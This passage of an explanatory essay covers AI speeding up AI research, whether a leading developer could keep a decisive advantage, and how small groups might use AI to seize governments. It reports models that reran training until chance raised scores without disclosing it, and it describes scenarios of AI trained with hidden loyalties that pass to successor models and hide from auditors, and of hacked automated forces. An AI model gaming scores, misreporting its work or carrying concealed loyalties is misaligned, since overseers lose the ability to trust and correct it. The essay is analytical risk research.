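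Ord's paper explains this by noting that real improvements come in rounds, in which researchers develop a method, train or modify a model with it, and then put the new model to work. He calls the length of a round the "generation time". If every round took at least a week, there would be at most 52 in a year. Each would add a finite amount, so A would still be finite at the end of the year.

Growth could nevertheless be faster than any exponential. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds the square of its current value, so that it grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity in a finite time, which is called a singularity, but the version with rounds of fixed length never does. If each round took half as long as the last, even adding 1 per round would produce a singularity. The length of rounds would have to keep shrinking towards zero, and Ord thinks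 this very unlikely because every kind of improvement needs some minimum time.

He finds a different course plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over from human researchers and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a very fast exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit. The training data or the type of chip might set that limit well below the highest possible intelligence.

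The process could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress. It would also be hard to tell early on what kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued, but it might look like the approach to one. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

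### How much AI research does AI do?

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Chan and colleagues cite later Anthropic figures for research and development as a whole, which show that AI completed 1% of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

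These numbers don't measure how much faster research became. If the 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone at its old pace, research would have been only about 35% faster. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

That increase is so large that engineers are probably also writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In a model by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, work other than coding can be a strict bottleneck. If such work used to take half of an engineer's time, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code produced. In one example of the extra work, given by Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors in April, which would have taken a person an estimated four years.

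Surveys of AI company staff don't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people tend to be bad at making such estimates.

It is also unclear how much progress would speed up if staff worked faster, since research depends on compute as well. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress in this way would require productivity gains about ten times as large as those it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that making staff about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its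 pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring Anthropic's models directly. It estimates that they were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is the best evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

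Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of improvement on a similar index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. AI was writing very little of Anthropic's code then. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the one in April 2024. But a new training method could have caused the recent acceleration too.

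Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. An r above 1 would mean that it compounds, but one measured speed-up can't show that the next will be larger. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment.

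AI has done much worse when it has had to think of the idea itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and neither write-up made this clear. Newer models that probably knew the paper still couldn't fully match its results, so carrying out the idea was difficult too.

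That test used a single, demanding method. The paper reported something that worked, whereas most attempts by human researchers don't produce anything as good. An average researcher with the same budget might also have failed.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) compared AI with humans by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors, who judged the results, rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, though the judges knew the questions best.

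Anthropic has reported that a team of Claude agents outperformed two researchers on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, the researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had a numerical score to improve, which probably explains much of the contrast with the work that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

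Anthropic argues that this limitation may not matter much because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a good reason to expect AI to accelerate research before it has good judgement about what to study. But the 17-month calculation assumes that AI can do everything, including choosing problems and recognising dead ends. As long as people have to do those things, they will limit how fast AI can improve AI.

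### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the stronger claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. One of its defenders, the philosopher David Chalmers, assumes that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad replies that such a dramatic claim needs strong evidence that growth in intelligence would keep accelerating over a very wide range, and he thinks its defenders haven't provided that evidence.

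He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A bottleneck in one part of the process can hold back the rest, and physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. He also points out that enormous increases in computing power have brought only roughly linear improvement in fields such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

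The growth equation already includes diminishing returns, so the history of chips shows that β is above zero but not that it exceeds λ. Chip makers had to add researchers slowly, but Chan and colleagues calculate that the AI research workforce could grow a hundredfold in months or years at full automation. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Thorstad could still be right about the outcome, since the estimates of r don't exclude values below 1.

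The argument from chess is weaker because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings use the logarithmic Elo scale, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. As Ord points out, steady progress in Elo is therefore exponential progress in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, which is as much a problem for anyone who claims that intelligence itself will grow exponentially as it is for Thorstad's argument.

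Physical limits exist, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far above human ability that would happen. Bottlenecks are Thorstad's best argument, because researchers have little data on compute requirements, hard-to-automate tasks and unavoidable delays. His demand for evidence has become easier to meet since 2024, now that METR has measured a speed-up, but doubling the pace of progress is still far short of what the hypothesis predicts.

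Claims about power depend on a much weaker assumption than the hypothesis Thorstad rejects. If AI research ran at ten times today's pace for two years and then stalled, AI might never become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But the field would still have made 20 years' worth of progress in less time than many legislatures take to pass a major law.

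## Would the first to build it keep a lasting lead?

A developer that reached superintelligence first would gain the most if nobody else could catch up or resist. Bostrom called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as enough technological and other advantages to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). He argued that a loop of AI improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one, which the leader could use to stop rivals from finishing their own systems. According to *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies – Chapter 5* (2020), a blog's notes on the chapter, a lead of months might be long enough to do this and establish a "singleton", a single world authority with no rivals.

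The United States had a much longer lead with the atomic bomb, which it tested in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested in August 1949, but it never used that lead to gain control over the Soviet Union. Members of a reading group disagreed about whether it could have, in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One thought that an early attack on Soviet cities might have let the United States dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, said that a government probably wouldn't accept equal chances of hegemony and destruction, but an AI that didn't mind risk might. If people control the AI, their fear of losing everything still restrains them. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group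 inside it would have struggled to do so.

It is also unclear how sudden progress would have to be to produce a decisive advantage. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce one, especially if it surprised most of the world. If change were slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that gradual progress could be enough.

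### What a three-month lead amounts to

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and the efficiency of their AI doubles every six months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, so it can run 1.4 times as many AI researchers on the same chips. If progress runs ten times faster, efficiency doubles every 0.6 months. The follower is still three months behind, but the leader is now ahead by a factor of 2^(3/0.6), or 32.

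The result is sensitive to how quickly training efficiency doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by about a factor of three each year, so efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. Chan and colleagues' more recent figure is 4.5 months.

| Efficiency doubles every | Three-month lead at today's pace | Three-month lead at ten times the pace |
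|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 1.3 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 32 times |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 times | About 100 times |

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, worries about AI companies because she thinks much faster research could widen the gaps between them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years, and she describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable.

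But a factor of 32 would last only while both developers kept up the faster pace. If the leader's AI reached a limit and stopped improving, the follower's AI would reach the same limit three months later and the factor would be back to 1. A lasting lead therefore requires the leader to use its advantage while it has one, such as by sabotaging the follower or buying up the chips the follower needs.

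The calculation also assumes that the delay stays at three months. If faster copying cut it to one month, the factor at ten times the pace would be about 3 instead of 32. A follower could also offset the leader's advantage with more chips. Having 1.5 times as many as the leader would more than cancel a factor of 1.4, but it would need 32 times as many to cancel a factor of 32.

### From research to power

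These ratios measure research capacity. In the fast case, the leader is ahead by as much research as would take 30 months at today's pace. It may know how to build much better robots or missiles, but building them still takes materials, factories, money and people who will cooperate or at least not interfere.

The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes questions to ask about any supposed route from AI to dominance, including what materials it needs, what could counter it, and how long someone would have to control the AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. A three-month lead is most likely to matter in cyberattacks, because nobody has to manufacture code. But disabling a rival's computers isn't the same as governing the rival, which may still have an army.

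In the 2014 discussion, one participant repeated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even then the team would have only a modest fraction of world output, and that at 1,000 times it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. The multiple required is now much smaller because AI companies have grown so much. Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion in September 2026.

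The participant objected that nobody needs half the world economy to dominate the world, because controlling the most important armies would be enough, and a sufficiently capable AI could steal resources it couldn't earn. Christiano thought governments were much more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious consequences. He did accept that if AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, partly because others would have to fail to see it coming.

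Cotra describes two ways a leading company might get power over its own government. It could sell its AI to the police and the army, which might come to depend on it because nothing else could defend them against equally powerful AI. But the company might have trained that AI to obey its chief executive instead of them. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

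If the company sells its AI to a government, it doesn't need to build factories, because the government already has weapons and gives the AI access to them. But the government would have to be careless about whom the AI obeys, or have no other supplier. Developing weapons in secret doesn't require the government's cooperation, but the company would have to build and test them without being stopped. This seems much harder to do in a few months, unless the weapons are mostly software.

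### Outgrowing everyone else

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, considers a route to dominance that requires no attack on anyone, in which the country that leads in AI simply outgrows the others. If all economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

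Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. In this model an economy twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and another with 1, and k is 0.01 a year. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, so the larger economy has gone from twice the size of the smaller to six times. The equation reaches infinity after 50 years, so at best it describes a limited period.

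Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries formed one trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to win by this method. The United States and its allies already have that much together, and Davidson thinks AI could get the United States there on its own. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%.

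No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on equipment and skills from many places. Davidson replies that a leading country might accept a temporary drop in output, even to a third of its former level, if its economy would soon be doubling every year or faster.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously than either of these objections. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn the most by selling their AI's services abroad. In his example, superintelligent AI tells German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and Germany then has robots that can make more robots. To outgrow the rest of the world, the US government would have to block profitable sales by companies competing fiercely to make them. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country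 could do this only with a large, well-coordinated effort. He finds it most plausible that the United States and its allies would do it together, to outgrow authoritarian states.

A lead of this kind could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. A country that was temporarily far ahead might claim most of the solar system's resources before others could reach them. Davidson isn't sure that the country's share of those resources could exceed its share of the world economy, but even a proportionate share would preserve an advantage that would otherwise disappear once other countries caught up technologically.

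Davidson considers a single company outgrowing the world unlikely, though "strikingly plausible". Suppose a company has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months and starts with $1 trillion of physical capital. If that capital doubled every month, it would grow to $512 trillion, compared with roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, which would leave the company with only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that he should have considered AI after an explosion in software progress, which could make the faster growth more plausible. Even then, the company would have to acquire its first $1 trillion of factories and robots and expand them 500-fold without its government intervening, and any government would notice long before the ninth month.

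### What lets rivals catch up?

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they already know what works. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length, it published a graph showing how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Developers can also buy access to a rival's model and train their own on its output.

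Spies and departing employees can give rivals information that the products don't reveal. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that US intelligence officials feared China could steal AI companies' work on breaking encryption. An engineer who changes jobs also has a good idea of which experiments failed. But if AI did most of the research, few people would know the details, so a rival would have fewer people to hire or bribe. A rival could still steal the model itself, which would transfer most of the leader's advantage at once.

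Price competition gives companies a reason to sell their best models widely and leaves the leader with less money for chips. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this model from the Chinese company Moonshot costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

Publishing the weights helps a developer that is short of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its capacity. Once the weights were public, other organisations could run the model on their own hardware. This gives them the same quality of AI, but a company with a tenth of the leader's chips can still run only about a tenth as many copies.

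Most of these channels depend on the leader selling or announcing something. A company that used its best AI only internally would escape price competition and be much harder to imitate. Cotra therefore suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use themselves, to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to have a third party check that they do both. She is less keen on deliberately keeping several companies evenly matched, because a close race leaves each of them less time to make its AI safe.

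### How large are the gaps now?

The best open-weight models are months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the scores of the best open-weight models and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched them. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

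Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to the real gap.

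| Comparison with the best closed models | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The leading closed developers are closer to one another. According to Willison, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 in October, Kimi at 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google at 53. These rankings change quickly. By early December, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

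In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert expects closed developers to pull ahead of open ones in at least one area, perhaps by training directly on user feedback. He thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than on ability, which makes revenue and hardware at least as important as current benchmark scores.

These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader were another three months ahead in private, its total lead over Kimi would be about six months. In the worked example, a six-month lead would be a factor of 2 at today's pace and 1,024 at ten times that pace. A few months of secrecy that hardly matter now could therefore matter much more if progress sped up.

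Ownership of the hardware is more concentrated than the ability to build leading models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the world's AI compute, but only Google is also among the three developers Cotra describes as level. A developer that rents its computers can have the best model and still lose the means to run it. This limits the developers' power, but it also means a handful of hardware owners could decide who gets to turn a good model into a large workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, so that no single country or company controls them all.

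### Can a government still compel an AI company?

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading company's best models off the market within hours. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, and officials soon doubted that its safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, describe a day of tense calls in which the officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

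When persuasion failed, the Commerce Department used export controls. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the company complied the same day but complained that the government hadn't specified its security concerns. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former government lawyer, treats this use of export controls as unprecedented.

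*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Cody thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable AI was available elsewhere. If so, small gaps between companies limit what a government gains by stopping one of them. They also make stopping one less disruptive, because customers can switch. Stopping a company far ahead of everyone else would be more disruptive, particularly if the army or the tax authorities couldn't work without its AI.

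The order also left the models in Anthropic's possession. A company using its best AI only internally would lose the work of its foreign staff under such an order, but no customers. Withdrawing a model from the public widens the gap between what its developer has and what everyone else can use, which is the opposite of what Cotra proposes.

Since June, the government's influence over releases has become more routine. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, describes officials choosing which organisations could use new models, a decision that had belonged to the companies. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that testing before release is formally voluntary, but industry executives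 consider it risky to skip. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and points out that the government hasn't published the framework behind it. A government can evidently make companies cooperate without a clear statute, but then the public can't easily tell what the government is asking for.

The commitments that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September, by contrast, leave oversight to the companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" document that recommends internal controls and external audits. The auditors report to a committee, which according to Mark Zuckerberg is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy. Three months before the signing, the same government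 had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the agreement is poor evidence that the companies are too strong to regulate. It does show that a government with power over companies may choose not to use it.

Of these cases, the dispute over cryptography comes closest to a real strategic advantage, because any intelligence agency would value the ability to break the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for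 a pause.

Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They announced no pause, and said they would move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that they won't publish their methods.

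It matters that the companies took their findings to the government. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, so the agency doesn't depend only on what companies choose to reveal. But officials can't restrict a discovery they don't know about, and a company that wanted an advantage over its government would have a strong reason to keep quiet. That advantage would last only if nobody else made the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that even a well-kept secret may not give its owner a long lead while several developers are at a similar level.

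During all three episodes, AI companies depended on their government's courts and police, and on chips and electricity that others could cut off. The episodes show that the government can compel a company under those conditions, but not whether it could compel one whose AI was defending the government's own computers, or one that could run its own factories and power plants. A reader of Cotra's essay thought partial or full nationalisation more likely than a company overpowering the state, with the executive branch deciding what the most advanced AI should obey. The company's lead would then pass to whoever controlled the executive branch.

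## How could a small group use it to seize a government?

Anyone who wants to seize a government needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. In March 1920, for example, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared the politician Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored his orders, and he gave up after four days.

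Refusal can also restrain a ruler who holds office legally. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but by then the public knew something was badly wrong. Even dictators depend on supporters to run the state, though *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that obedient AI could take over this work.

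An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of a state in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. The most detailed analysis is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as planning, hacking and designing weapons, and that can control robots that could replace soldiers. Such AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent at everything. Davidson puts the chance of such a coup at about 10% over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*.

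### How coups succeed

The political scientists Powell and Thyne define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting executive. According to *coups and regimes*, an online study that uses their data, there have been 491 attempts since 1950, and 245 succeeded. The average country has therefore faced an attempt about once every 25 years.

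That average covers large differences over time and between countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s and four or five a year after 2010. But ADF Magazine reports that 11 African countries have had military takeovers since 2020. Forethought cites research showing that coups have been rare in stable democracies and tend to happen in countries that mix democracy with autocracy.

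Statistics based on Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup count only attempts by people within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They would leave out a takeover by the head of an AI company, who isn't part of the state, or by a president who dissolves the legislature, since the president is already the sitting executive. The rarity of coups in rich democracies is therefore only partly reassuring.

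According to a review in Australian Outlook, Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that coup plotters win by convincing senior officers that most of the army has already joined them, not through brute force or popularity. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers try to join whichever side they expect the others to join, because they can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

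A commander with an army of obedient machines wouldn't need to persuade soldiers to join a coup. A human army could also be vulnerable if its officers all took advice from the same AI system. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack that system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that about half of all coup attempts succeed because plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore reflects how much risk plotters will accept and is a poor measure of how secure governments are. If this is right, AI that helped plotters might lead mainly to more attempts, with about the same proportion succeeding. In Capozza's model, weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power matter, and adding more people makes no difference. Forethought similarly notes that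 a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army.

### Doing without human supporters

A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret. If each member independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of five people has a 95% chance of staying secret, a plot of 100 has a 37% chance, and a plot of 1,000 has practically no chance.

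Forethought's most straightforward concern is AI that is openly loyal to whoever holds an office. In one scenario, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state wants them to obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. Such loyalty is hard to rule out because leaders have legitimate authority and ordinary reasons to want obedient staff.

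Copies of one AI model would behave much more alike than soldiers do. If a general gives an illegal order to 1,000 soldiers, some will probably obey and others won't. If the order goes to 1,000 copies of the same model, nearly all might obey or nearly all might refuse. AI that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a human army, but whether it refused would depend on how its developers had trained it.

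AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If AI did the company's research, the executive could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until systems with the hidden loyalty were running weapons. Forethought considers this very difficult today because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice. Anthropic's figures from August suggest that AI did about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision, so people were still closely involved in most of the work. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will be in a position to notice a hidden loyalty being added.

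Exclusive access to the strongest systems would help a small group even if it hadn't tampered with anyone else's AI. A few executives or officials could have millions of expert strategists, hackers and weapons designers working for them alone. They could also use these systems to conceal loyalties from auditors with weaker AI. The size of a company's lead matters most here, because a small group gains little from private access to AI that is only slightly better than everyone else's.

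### Automated forces

Forethought describes four ways of using automated forces in a coup. A leader could command them, if they would obey that leader's orders even when illegal. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into them. Someone with much better cyber capabilities than the army could hack them, which would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the systems and reused the same software. A group could also build its own force.

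All but the last require an army to have automated much of its fighting. Building a private force avoids that requirement, but today a government would notice such a large project and stop it. In Forethought's scenario, a company has already replaced its employees and built a huge civilian robot industry when the government tries to break it up. Its chief executive then orders the robots to make an army of small drones. The company doesn't need to hide its factories, but the scenario assumes that the government let one company build them without finding out what they could make or who controlled them.

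### Erosion from within

An elected leader could remove the checks on his power gradually, with little or no violence. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies today decline more often this way than through classic coups. AI could help such a leader because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. A president with unlimited AI investigators could have them examine every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign spending. Each investigation might be lawful, and the abuse would lie in the choice of targets.

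Replacing officials with obedient AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Forethought worries most about this happening in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In its most extreme scenario, a head of state takes personal control of the country's best AI, uses it to win elections by landslides, and blames a foreign power for a cyberattack he ordered. He then invokes emergency powers and eventually replaces the legislature.

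Of these routes, erosion from within seems the easiest to begin in an established democracy. It needs office software rather than robot soldiers, it starts with someone who already has legal authority, and it can stop and resume without becoming an obvious coup. But it is slower, which gives courts, voters and journalists more chances to respond.

### AI companies as possible usurpers

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes AI companies among those who might seize power. The warning is more credible because it counts against his own industry, but it may also help Anthropic look like the responsible company. He stresses that he isn't claiming any of the risks he describes is certain or even likely.

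Amodei's essay is about "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, though it could operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A company with such AI could therefore use huge numbers of copies for planning and hacking, but it would have no soldiers.

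A small group might also gain power over a government without meaning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, distinguishes a deliberate coup from an unintentional seizure of power, in which a government comes to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic work. This could happen without anyone breaking the law, and elections could continue. Cotra similarly fears that the police and the army might come to depend on a company's AI.

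### Are the necessary abilities appearing?

The clearest evidence concerns hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. In the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models made or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier network tests.

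The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. But a company's own executives might be able to use a version without safeguards. More important, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An army would presumably have people and AI guarding the systems that control its weapons.

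The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Its paper, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. These models can evidently do work that once took skilled hackers. The tests don't show that they could seize a defended military network and keep control of it while its owners tried to take it back.

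Physical force is much further from being automated. Drones are common in war, but no country has replaced its soldiers with machines that could occupy a capital by themselves. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all physical tasks. Governments are adopting AI sooner in computer security. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), for example, describes British work on using the most advanced models to defend government systems.

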